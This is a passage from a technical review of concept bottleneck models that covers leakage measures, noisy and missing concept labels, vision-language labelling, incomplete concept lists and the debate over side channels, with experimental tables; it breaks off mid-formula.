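The leakage scores can't detect proxies. A model that predicts "striped wing" perfectly by detecting water, and outputs only 0 or 1, has no leakage. The scores can also miss leakage in a concept the model predicts badly, because mistakes reduce the information the predicted value carries about the task, leaked information increases it, and the score shows only the net change.

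A low score is also meaningless if the label predictor doesn't rely on the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of zero for a design called ECBM, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary bottleneck model. ECBM's scores were low because it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so its predictions don't depend on extra information in them. The researchers scored only one training run of each design.

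Some models represent each concept as a list of numbers. Parisini and colleagues could not use the scores on those lists because estimates of mutual information depend on the list's length, so they compared the raw information across models instead. Stronger training on the concepts increased the information that each list carried about the other concepts. Interventions on these models can also work well despite heavy leakage, so a successful intervention is weaker evidence against leakage than it would be in an ordinary bottleneck model.

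Later papers have begun to use the scores, but not always in the same form. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides both terms of the ICL by the entropy of the predicted concepts, while the original divides the second term by the entropy of the true concepts. ICL figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### Rounding the concepts

The simplest check for leakage is to retrain the label predictor on rounded concept values and measure task accuracy again. In the black-wing example, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%, which exposes the leak. If a model's concept accuracy is perfect, rounding removes all leakage because the rounded values match the concept labels. Otherwise, some leakage may remain. For example, if a model wrongly marks a concept "absent" for every bird of one species, that error still gives the label predictor information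 about the species.

Rounding also discards information that the label predictor should have, because a value of 0.55 may mean that the model is unsure. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for one class and easy for the other, so uncertainty about the concept was a good clue to the class. With rounded concepts, task accuracy was only 51.9%. A drop in accuracy after rounding may therefore come from lost uncertainty, not only from leakage.

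Their solution is to run the concept predictor many times with different neurons randomly switched off, round the result each time, and average the rounded results. An average of 0.6 means the model predicted "present" in 60% of the runs. This raised accuracy to 95.2% on the dataset where uncertainty was useful. On the four clusters, where any accuracy above chance had to come from leakage, accuracy stayed at 49.7%. Averaging the values without rounding them first brought the leakage back, with 83.7% accuracy on the clusters. The method needs many runs per example.

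Even rounded concepts can contain more information than people expect. The true labels of the 100 random concepts, all zeros and ones, were enough to tell odd digits from even ones 78.3% of the time. A label predictor can recognise combinations of yes-or-no answers that mean nothing to a person, and a longer list of concepts allows more combinations. Rounding also doesn't help detect a proxy, because it leaves the evidence behind each answer unchanged.

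## When concept labels are missing or wrong

A concept curve shows how often a network's predictions match the recorded labels, so faulty labels can change the curve even if the network detects the concept just as well. Random errors in the held-out labels lower a good model's score, but errors that follow a pattern can raise the score of a model that has learned the pattern.

### Images without a label

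Suppose annotators labelled "striped wing" in 70% of the held-out images, and the model is right on 90% of those. Its accuracy over all the images is 63% if it gets every unlabelled image wrong and 93% if it gets every one right. If a share $q$ of the images has labels and accuracy on them is $a$, the accuracy $A$ over all images satisfies

$$qa \le A \le qa + (1-q).$$

The bounds are $1-q$ apart, here 30 points, however well the model does on the labelled images.

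If a model is 90% accurate on the labelled images, reporting 90% for the whole set assumes that the unlabelled images are similar. That is reasonable if the annotators worked through a shuffled list until the money ran out, but not if they skipped blurred photographs or birds with half-hidden wings, which are probably harder for the model too. If they skipped 30% of the images and the model gets 70% of those right, its overall accuracy is 84%. The 90% figure can also be too low. If a hospital records a finding only when a doctor was unsure enough to ask for a second opinion, the labelled cases are harder than the rest.

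Missing labels make recall even less certain. Suppose 700 of 1,000 images have labels, and 70 of those 700 show a striped wing. The model finds 63 of the 70, a recall of 90%. It also predicts "present" for 20 of the 300 unlabelled images. Recall over all 1,000 images could be as high as 92%, if those 20 predictions are right and the model missed no striped wings among the other 280, or as low as 18%, if all 20 are false alarms and the other 280 all show striped wings.

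Labelling a random sample of the skipped images greatly improves the accuracy estimate. If someone labels 100 of the 300 at random and the model is right on 75, the estimate for the whole set is $0.63 + 0.3 \times 0.75$, or 85.5%, and sampling the skipped images adds a standard error of only about 1.3 points. Without this sample, the concept curve covers only the images that annotators chose to label, so it may level off while the network is still improving on the harder images they skipped.

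### Blanks recorded as "absent"

In some datasets, someone has filled in every missing label with "absent". Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a striped wing, but annotators marked only the 60 with bold stripes. The table compares a model that detects every striped wing with one that has learned from these labels to detect only bold stripes.

| | Detects every striped wing | Detects only bold stripes |
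|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the recorded labels | 96% | 100% |
| Precision against the recorded labels | 60% | 100% |
| Real accuracy | 100% | 96% |
| Real recall | 100% | 60% |

If faint stripes are not labeled as stripes, a network that learns bold stripes first and faint ones later will lose measured precision as it improves, for example falling from 100% to 60%. A practitioner who saw only the curve might blame overfitting or the learning rate and go back to an earlier, worse checkpoint.

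The zeros that Koh and colleagues entered for unassessed knee findings carry this risk. Furby and colleagues faced a similar problem with CheXpert, the chest x-ray dataset they used for their experiments on real images. A program extracted the labels for its 223,414 training images from radiologists' written reports, and Furby and colleagues entered "absent" for missing values and "present" for uncertain ones. Three radiologists had labelled the 234 validation images and eight had labelled the 668 test images, so faults in the training labels didn't carry over into the scoring. But the test set is small, and a finding in 2% of patients would appear in only about 13 images.

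For training, the builder can leave the blanks out of the loss. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* trains its concept predictor only on pairs of image and concept that have a label. One way to write such a loss is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\, L\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ has a label for concept $j$ and 0 if it doesn't.

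*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the two approaches on ImageNet with 4,751 concepts. The object detector OWLv2 supplied the labels, but it checked each training image only for concepts associated with that image's class. Task accuracy was 81.91% when unchecked concepts counted as absent and 81.44% when the loss ignored them. Judging by task accuracy alone would slightly favor counting them as absent, even though people who inspected 453 image-concept pairs found that an unchecked concept can't be assumed absent.

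The higher accuracy may come from filling the blanks with zeros. Each class had its own set of checked concepts, so the pattern of zeros partly identifies the class, and a network can learn to reproduce that pattern. When the researchers removed the unchecked concepts from the model trained on zeros, its accuracy rose to 86.46%. The same clue probably raised that figure too, because choosing which concepts to remove requires knowing which ones belong to the class.

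### Random errors

Let $\gamma$ be the share of held-out labels that are wrong, and suppose the errors are unrelated to the model's own. A model with real accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$m = a(1-\gamma) + (1-a)\gamma = \gamma + (1-2\gamma)a.$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 80%, and an improvement in real accuracy from 80% to 90% appears as a rise from 68% to 74%. The accuracy curve keeps its shape but is flatter and has a lower maximum. A practitioner who has estimated the fraction of wrong labels, $\gamma$, by relabelling a sample can recover the real accuracy from the measured accuracy $m$ as $(m-\gamma)/(1-2\gamma)$. This correction fails if the model has learned the annotators' mistakes, because its errors are then correlated with theirs.

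Errors in the training labels affect the network itself. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label with a fixed probability and scored the trained models against unflipped labels. They used CUB and AwA2, a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. The table gives their CUB results. The fourth column shows the independent model's task accuracy when a simulated expert corrects every concept.

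| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy, independent | Task accuracy, independent | After correcting every concept | Concept accuracy, joint | Task accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 92.4% | – |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

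The independent model's concept accuracy fell by only 11 points, but its task accuracy fell almost to zero. With 112 concepts, an 11-point drop raises the number of wrong concepts per bird from about four to about 16. Even after all of these were corrected, the model trained at 40% noise was less accurate than the clean model without any corrections, because its label predictor had also learned from wrong labels.

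By contrast, the joint model still named half the birds correctly at 40% noise, although only 57.3% of its concept values were right. Its task labels were correct, and joint training let it use them to encode the species in the concept values. A practitioner who saw only task accuracy would choose the joint model, even though its concepts are much less accurate.

The noise reduced accuracy much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues called a concept susceptible if its accuracy fell by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts were susceptible. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips, similar concepts were susceptible each time. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the label predictor were all susceptible.

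They suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise drowns out the rare ones. Arithmetic supports the second explanation. If a concept appears in 10% of images and 40% of labels are flipped, 42% of images are labeled "present", and only one in seven of those labels is right. A network that can't tell which images have the concept will tend to answer "absent", which is right for most species and wrong for every species that has the concept. That could explain how accuracy fell below 50%. Measuring recall would reveal this problem, which average accuracy mostly hides.

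Flipping labels only within related groups, such as wing colours, did similar damage. At 40% noise on AwA2, concept accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.3%, but task accuracy fell from 86.5% to 41.9%.

Park and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights $w$ that keep the loss low even after a small change $\varepsilon$ to them:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho} L(w + \varepsilon).$$

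The second remedy is to have an expert correct the model's most uncertain concept predictions, those with probabilities closest to 0.5. The next table shows how much each remedy improved task accuracy on CUB.

| Training and corrections | 20% of labels flipped | 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, none | 50.3% | 4.0% |
| Sharpness-aware training, none | 54.2% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary training, 10 random concepts | 62.1% | 6.3% |
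| Ordinary training, 10 least certain concepts | 82.0% | 10.7% |
| Sharpness-aware training, 10 least certain concepts | 85.1% | 12.4% |

Most of the gain came from choosing the right concepts to correct, and at 40% noise neither remedy fixed the model. Choosing by uncertainty also works better for random errors than systematic ones. If missing labels were recorded as "absent" in the training data, the model may predict with high confidence that a faintly striped wing has no stripes, and choosing by uncertainty could miss the error.

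### Species labels against image labels

The usual CUB labels describe a species rather than an individual photograph, and they contain systematic errors. Saralajew and colleagues trained models on these labels and on the original judgements of individual photographs, then scored each model against both. They tested three designs: a jointly trained bottleneck model; the model from *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), which represents each concept with a list of numbers; and a model that scores each concept from a single image patch 33 pixels wide.

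| Trained on | Scored against | Joint bottleneck | Concept embeddings | Small patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels | Species labels | 94.6% | 94.9% | 90.4% |
| Species labels | Image labels | 81.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Image labels | Image labels | 80.0% | 79.8% | 74.8% |
| Image labels | Species labels | 84.1% | 84.1% | 77.7% |

A model trained on species labels therefore scores about 0.95 or 0.81 with the first two designs, depending on which labels the practitioner scores it against.

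Saralajew and colleagues interpret these results in two ways. In an appendix, they call the two sets of labels "substantially consistent" and say that both capture the same attributes, since a model trained on either set scores about 80% against the other. They consider image labels the more faithful choice for training because models trained on them still do well against the species labels. They are stricter in the main text, where they argue that because the two sets agree on about 82% of pairs, a model can score well above that on species labels only by predicting what is typical of the species, including features the photograph doesn't show.

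The evidence for consistency is weak, because most bird attributes are rare and a model can reach high accuracy by usually answering "absent". When Saralajew and colleagues trained and tested the first two designs on image labels, accuracy was about 80%, but AUC was only 0.64 for the joint model and 0.67 for the concept embeddings. If AUC here means the area under the ROC curve, random guessing would give 0.5.

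The stricter reading also goes a little too far, because the 82% measures how often one paid worker agreed with the species label, and some of the disagreements are the worker's mistakes. A model that judged every photograph correctly could therefore score above 82%. In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked as present a concept that the species label listed as absent. Some of these workers probably saw a female or a young bird with different markings, and others probably confused two colours. Only careful relabelling could show how many disagreements had each cause. Keeping only the labels workers were certain about raised agreement to just 84% and discarded about 45% of the pairs.

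The model with small patches gives better evidence for the stricter reading, because the researchers could see exactly which patch produced each concept value. Using only concepts that the model had correctly predicted as present, they counted how often that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct part of the bird, in images 224 pixels wide.

| Part the concept describes | Trained on species labels | Trained on image labels |
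|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The head is a good clue to the species, so a model trained on species labels can also use it to predict the wing and tail. Training on image labels reduced this shortcut, though the model still rarely used the right place for tails and legs. It located most parts better than the model trained on species labels, even though its own concept accuracy was about 16 points lower. Choosing a set of labels because models score higher on it can therefore make the learned concepts worse.

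### Labels from vision-language models

Builders increasingly use vision-language models to label concepts. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with the recorded ones on three datasets. Shapes3d has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to tell whether a scene contains a red pill. CelebA has 39 concepts for predicting a celebrity's recorded gender. CUB has its usual 112 concepts.

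The table compares three sources of concept labels. CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase, Grounding DINO finds described objects in an image, and LLaVA-Phi3 answers questions about an image. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over the concepts.

| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
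| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The labels were worst on the simplest pictures, which were synthetic scenes. Colours and shapes are familiar concepts, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the scenes were too unlike the photographs the labelling models were trained on. A labeller that works well on birds therefore needs a new check before it can be trusted on another kind of image.

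They then trained bottleneck models with each source of labels and measured task performance, concept performance and leakage. Their leakage measure starts by ordering the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the task, weakest first. For the first $\ell$ concepts, they train one linear classifier to predict the task from the model's concept values and another to predict it from the true labels. The leakage gap is the difference in F1:

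$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{model}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell).$$

If the predicted values of barely relevant concepts are much better for the task than the true labels, they must contain something extra. The overall score averages the positive gaps and scales the result so that 1 is the maximum:

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell).$$

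Suppose there are three concepts, the true labels give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the predicted values give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. The positive gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, and their sum divided by the three steps is 0.1. Since $Z$ is 0.3, LEAK is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33.

Each cell below gives task F1, the concept score and LEAK, in that order. Two of the models use CLIP. LaBo takes CLIP's similarity scores directly as its concept values, while LF-CBM trains a network to reproduce them.

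| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 0.99, 0.99, 0.18 | 0.95, 0.75, 0.41 | 0.69, 0.91, 0.10 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54, 0.17, 0.14 | 0.95, 0.51, 0.99 | 0.66, 0.43, 0.02 |
| CLIP, LaBo | 0.76, 0.31, 0.81 | 0.97, 0.38, 0.42 | 0.27, 0.25, 0.01 |
| CLIP, LF-CBM | 0.96, 0.31, 0.64 | 0.99, 0.41, 0.53 | 0.68, 0.25, 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52, 0.24, 0.06 | 0.98, 0.32, 0.92 | 0.60, 0.79, 0.02 |

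Task performance did not reliably show how well a model had learned the concepts. On CelebA, the two models with the highest concept scores had the lowest task F1. On CUB, LF-CBM classified birds nearly as well as the model trained on recorded labels, but its concept score was only 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the other model. Debole and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are not yet an accurate substitute for expert annotation, and that labels from these models can also worsen leakage and the mixing of concepts, depending on the dataset.

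Debole and colleagues describe the concept score as the average area under the ROC curve, but many of the values are far below the 0.5 that guessing would give, so it is safer to use them only for comparing models. LEAK is also hard to compare across datasets. If true concept labels already predict the task well, $Z$ is small, so a small gap produces a large score. The low values on CUB may be due to the labels rather than an absence of leakage. If the recorded labels are the usual species-wide ones, a long enough list of them identifies every species, so predicted values can hardly improve on them.

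The labelling models were also fairly small, and Debole and colleagues expect larger ones to do better but need more computation. A builder who uses a newer model can test it the same way, by computing precision and recall for each concept on a sample that people have labelled.

Park and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT which of the CUB concepts each species has. They report only 21.8% agreement with the recorded labels. This is probably not the simple share of labels that match, because answering "absent" every time would match more often. A bottleneck model trained on ChatGPT's labels still reached 68.5% task accuracy, compared with 74.3% for recorded labels and 50.3% when 20% of labels were randomly flipped. ChatGPT made the same errors for every photograph of a species, so the wrong labels could still form a pattern that identifies the species, which random flips destroy. Consistent errors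 are therefore easier to miss, because the model still names birds fairly well even though its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

### Training with few labels

Semi-supervised methods train on a small set of images with concept labels and a larger set without them. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) applies this approach to bottleneck models to reduce the cost of annotation. Many semi-supervised methods use pseudo-labelling, in which a program predicts the missing labels and the network trains on those predictions.

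*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses the ordinary concept loss to compare predictions with recorded labels on labelled images, and an alignment loss to compare them with pseudo-labels on unlabelled images. It reports concept accuracy and AUC as well as diagnostic performance, and compares the results with those of a fully supervised model.

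Pseudo-labels can help train a network, but they shouldn't be used to measure its accuracy. If 85% of them are correct, a model that reproduces them exactly will score 100% against them, but its true accuracy will be 85%. The held-out set therefore needs human labels, even if most of the training set has none.

*Concept Embedding Models* trains on random subsets of CUB's 112 concepts, so whole concepts are missing rather than the labels for some images. Task and concept accuracy fell only slightly for concept embeddings and for a hybrid model with extra unlabelled units, but more for ordinary bottlenecks. The hybrid model didn't respond well to interventions, so its accuracy was of little use to someone who wanted to correct it. If the labels are CUB's species-wide ones, as is usual, the test is easier than it sounds, and the result may not carry over to x-rays.

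### What to relabel first

Relabelling everything is rarely practical, so it is better to correct the held-out set before the training set. The held-out set is smaller, and correcting it makes the scores of all saved checkpoints more accurate. The sample sizes below are rules of thumb.

1. Separate blanks from "absent". For each concept, count the held-out images recorded as present, as absent and not at all. If the dataset has already merged the last two, find out from its documentation or its annotators how they handled images they didn't judge.
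2. Choose about 20 concepts. Start with those whose correction repairs the most wrong outputs, then add concepts with many blanks, concepts with values often near 0.5, and any whose curve rises and then falls.
3. For each one, relabel 50 random images recorded as "present" and 50 recorded as "absent", or 2,000 judgements in all. If 5 of 50 labels are wrong, the error rate is 10% with a standard error of about 4 points. If none are wrong, the rate is probably below 6%. Add 50 blanks where there are many. Two people should judge each image without seeing the species, the old label or the model's prediction, and a third can settle disagreements.
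4. Look harder for missed examples of rare concepts. If 4% of images have the label "present" and 2% of the "absent" labels are wrong, the dataset has missed about a third of the images that show the concept, yet 50 "absent" images would contain only one of them on average. Relabel extra images for which the model predicts "present" against the record, but keep the random sample too, and weight each group by its real size when combining them.
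5. Where more than about 5% of labels are wrong, continue until at least 100 held-out images are known to show the concept. A recall of 80% then has a standard error of 4 points.
6. Rescore all the saved checkpoints. If a dip disappears, the labels caused it. If it remains, look for a fault in the network or the probe.
7. Relabel training images for the concepts with the most errors, retrain, and score the new model on the corrected held-out set.

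The random sample in step 3 matters because it includes images on which the model and the recorded label agree. Suppose a model matches the recorded label on 900 of 1,000 images. The builder relabels only the 100 mismatches, finds that the model was right on 60, and reports 96% accuracy. If 5% of the 900 matching labels are also wrong, the model is wrong on those 45 images too, and its real accuracy is 91.5%.

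## When the concept list leaves out something the task needs

Relabelling improves the curves of listed concepts, but a concept that nobody listed has no labels to correct and no accuracy curve. Suppose two sparrows differ only in leg colour, and the list covers wings, beaks and bellies but not legs. A model can predict every listed concept perfectly on held-out photographs and still rely on leg colour to name the bird, if that information reaches the label predictor as leakage or by a route that bypasses the concepts. Without either, the model can only guess between the two sparrows, but its concept curves would look the same.

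### How to tell whether a list is complete

A concept list is complete if the input adds almost nothing to what the concepts already reveal about the output. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* expresses this with mutual information, the measure that also defines leakage:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, X) \approx 0.$$

$H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the true concepts, and $H(Y \mid C, X)$ is what remains for someone who also has the image. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) calls a list incomplete whenever $H(Y \mid C)$ is above zero. The two definitions differ if, for example, two species look identical in photographs. Neither the concepts nor the image can separate them, so adding another visible concept wouldn't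 help.

A concept list can be missing almost no information on average and still fail completely on a few classes. With 200 equally common species, the two sparrows make up 1% of the photographs. Leg colour would add one bit of information on those photographs and none on the rest, which averages to 0.01 of the 7.6 bits needed to name a species. The builder therefore has to check individual classes as well as the average.

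The easiest check is to compare the number of classes with the number of possible concept combinations, which is at most $2^k$ for $k$ yes-or-no concepts. One test in *Concept Embedding Models* uses six such concepts to sort celebrity photographs into 256 classes, but six concepts have only 64 combinations, so they can't separate all the classes. If there are enough combinations, the builder can look for classes that share the same concept labels. If labels vary within a class, the builder can group examples by their combination of labels and see how often one group contains different outputs. Grouping works only for short lists, because with a long list almost every combination may occur just once.

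For longer lists, Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one and moving to more flexible ones. If even the flexible ones aren't accurate enough, the list is probably incomplete. The table shows how accurate such predictors were before and after the team removed concepts. In the last column, the list was complete, but the team had changed the rule connecting concepts to output and used only a linear predictor.

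| Data | Concepts kept | Full list | Shortened list | Full list, changed rule, linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a table | 2 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| Flat shapes | 3 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| Solid shapes | 4 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% | 85.9% |
| CUB | 22 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% | – |
| Skin lesions | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% | – |

The task in the first row is to say whether at least two of three concepts are present. Removing the third concept lowers accuracy from 100% to 78.6%. In about 58% of examples, the remaining two concepts agree and so determine the answer. In the other 42%, the answer depends on the missing concept and the predictor has to guess, so the best possible accuracy is about 79%.

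The last column shows that a weak label predictor can produce the same symptom as a short list. In the simplest case, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the answer completely, but a linear predictor can get at most three of the four combinations right. As in error tracing, fitting a more flexible predictor to the true concepts separates the two causes. (The 68.7% is puzzling, since a linear predictor can follow the changed rule for that dataset exactly as Parisini and colleagues print it. The figures for the shapes are better evidence.)

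A perfect score on true concepts can also mislead. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) trained a logistic regression on the true CUB concepts and got 100%. Those labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so the result shows that no two species share a combination of concepts, but it doesn't show that the features visible in a photograph are enough to name the bird.

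Parisini and colleagues also suggest training an ordinary network without concept labels to estimate how accurate any model could be on the task. But comparing that network with a predictor that uses true concepts can fail to reveal that concepts are missing. On CUB, 22 species-wide concepts give 83.6% accuracy, which means that the 200 species have only about 167 different combinations, so the list is too short. Networks that work from the photographs may well score below 83.6%, and the comparison would then not reveal the problem. A more direct test is to train one predictor on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the image. The difference between their held-out log losses (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) estimates $I(Y;X \mid C)$.

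### Designs that let extra information through

If the list is too short and nobody can extend it, the builder can give the label predictor another source of information. *Concept Embedding Models* does this by computing two lists of numbers for each concept from the image, $\hat{c}_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^{-}$ for "absent". The model predicts a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present and passes on a mixture:

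$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^{-}.$$

If the model gives "striped wing" a probability of 0.1 and a person corrects it to 1, the label predictor receives only the "present" list instead of a mixture that is nine-tenths the "absent" list. Both lists depend on the image and can contain other details, such as leg colour, so the correction doesn't erase those details. During training, the program randomly replaces each probability with the true value a quarter of the time, so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

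A side channel is simpler. The model computes extra numbers $z$ from the image, without concept labels, and the label predictor receives them along with the concept predictions $\hat{c}$, so $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, z)$. Opsahl and Antun built side channels by connecting an earlier layer directly to the output layer. They aimed for accuracy rather than interpretability, and their models were generally the most accurate in their tests, which used small training sets. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has a similar structure, with about 100,000 unlabelled features.

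When a model has a side channel, its label predictor may use little else. This may be why hybrid models, which have such a channel, respond poorly to corrections. A practitioner can test for this by fixing $z$ at its training average and measuring how far task accuracy falls. If it falls from 75% to 10%, the listed concepts explain little of what the model does, however accurately it predicts them.

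### The case for a strict bottleneck

Parisini and colleagues argue that a bottleneck should carry only information about its concepts. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts for a local biopsy don't cover. If the model encodes clues about spread in its value for tumour grade, a clinician who reads "grade 3" can't see why the model recommends a treatment. If she corrects the grade, she also changes the hidden clue, and the new recommendation may have nothing to do with the grade.

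Their experiments support the claim that short concept lists encourage leakage. For each of five datasets, they trained models on the full list and a shortened one, with three strengths of training on the concepts. Leakage was higher with the shortened list in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and training harder on the concepts generally didn't prevent it.

They are also sceptical of concept embeddings, because task accuracy on CUB hardly changes even with 90% of the concepts removed. This suggests that the listed concepts contributed little that the model couldn't get elsewhere. On CUB and one synthetic dataset, they found that, of the two lists of numbers for a concept, the one matching the concept's true value was more informative about the output. Training with random corrections encourages this, because a correction always selects the matching list. A correction may then improve the output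 because it selects the more informative list, not because the model reasons from the concept.

Opsahl and Antun made tiny changes to images that changed the predicted class but left every predicted concept the same. This worked on 57.4% of CUB test images and on 26.6% and 35.5% of images in two synthetic datasets. Someone who read the concepts would see the same explanation for two different answers. The CUB model got at least 15 concepts wrong in about half of the images, and its label predictor received unrounded concept values. The attack cannot work on a model that rounds its concepts to yes or no before predicting the class, because the same concepts then always give the same answer.

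If the concepts aren't sufficient for the task and no further labels are available, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model with that dataset.

### The case for letting some information through

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga) argues that requiring a complete concept list would rule out most real tasks, because labelling concepts is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need. Generating the list automatically doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting models are still usually less accurate than ordinary networks. A strict bottleneck with a short list explains only part of the task, so Espinosa Zarlenga sees little reason to prefer it to a more accurate model whose explanation is just as incomplete.

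To show how missing concepts reduce task accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga trained bottleneck models on CUB with progressively shorter concept lists. Accuracy fell more in models that limit leakage, such as independent ones, than in models that allow it. For his other experiments, he kept 7 of the 28 groups of concepts, chosen at random, which left 22 of the 112 concepts.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the extra information $R$ in the model's concept representations contains whatever the listed concepts lack:

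$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

The second, localisation, means that information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. If the side channel also encoded wing colour, correcting the "wing colour" value would leave the old colour in the side channel.

To encourage both, he adds a term to joint training. For a model with a side channel, the loss on one example becomes

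$$L_Y\big(f(\hat{c}, z); y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(\hat{c}_j; c_j\big) + \lambda_{\text{int}}\, L_Y\big(f(c, z); y\big).$$

The last term is the task loss after replacing every predicted concept with the true one. It rewards a label predictor that uses the concepts when they are right and takes only the remainder from $z$. He proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this term is the same as maximising sufficiency. He has no such proof for localisation, but he hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading wing colour from its own slot is simpler than encoding it a second time elsewhere.

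The main test used 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units, with $\lambda_{\text{int}} = 5$. This model classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck model. Their average areas under the ROC curve for the concepts were nearly the same, at 93.7% and 93.9%. Without the new term, large side channels had made models almost unresponsive to concept corrections, but with it, corrections raised accuracy. After several corrections, the model was more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected.

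That last comparison is the best evidence that the side channel supplied something the list lacked. The 26-point difference before any corrections doesn't measure incompleteness alone, because a side channel also helps with errors in predicting the concepts and with the limits of the independent model's linear label predictor. Parisini and colleagues got 83.6% from the true values of 22 CUB concepts, apparently the same ones, using a more flexible label predictor. If they are the same, much of the independent model's shortfall probably came from those errors or the linear predictor, not from the missing concepts.

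Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models weigh the concepts. For each species, he listed the five bottleneck units with the largest weights. The lists for the leaky and independent models shared 4.31 units on average, almost as many as the lists for two independent models trained with different random seeds (4.45). Without the new term, the overlap was 2.01. He concludes that the leaky model uses concepts much as the independent one does. But 500 small weights can together matter more than five large ones, and an unlabelled unit with a wide range of values needs only a small weight to have a large effect. Fixing the side channel at its average would better test how much the leaky model relies on it.

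Another of his experiments makes it harder to use corrections as proof of interpretability. He trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, chose 22 of its neurons, and applied only the task loss and the new term. The network learned to respond well when a person corrected those neurons by inserting true concept values, but the neurons' own values were less accurate, with an average area under the ROC curve of 80.8%. Per-concept accuracy is still necessary to detect such unreliable concepts.

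He concedes that leakage can severely reduce the benefit of corrections when the inputs differ from the training data, and that it may make shortcuts easier for the label predictor to use. He calls these concerns legitimate and doesn't try to disprove them, but argues that shortcuts are a general problem of neural networks. That is true, but one reason for building a bottleneck is to expose shortcuts, and a side channel allows shortcuts that no concept curve measures.

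The method also depends on how a correction works. In models with one value per concept and no side channel, replacing the value erases any information leaked into it. When trained with the new term on a version of AwA2, the animal dataset, with only 9 of its 85 concepts, these models started out more accurate than the independent model but lost accuracy as their concepts were corrected.

### When correcting a concept does harm

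In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues showed that sufficiency and localisation aren't enough to make corrections safe. Their paper is partly a joint test by people who had argued opposite sides, since its authors include both Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a senior author of Parisini and colleagues' work.

They define harm as the increase in average task loss after someone corrects a set of concepts $S$:

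$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_{\varnothing},$$

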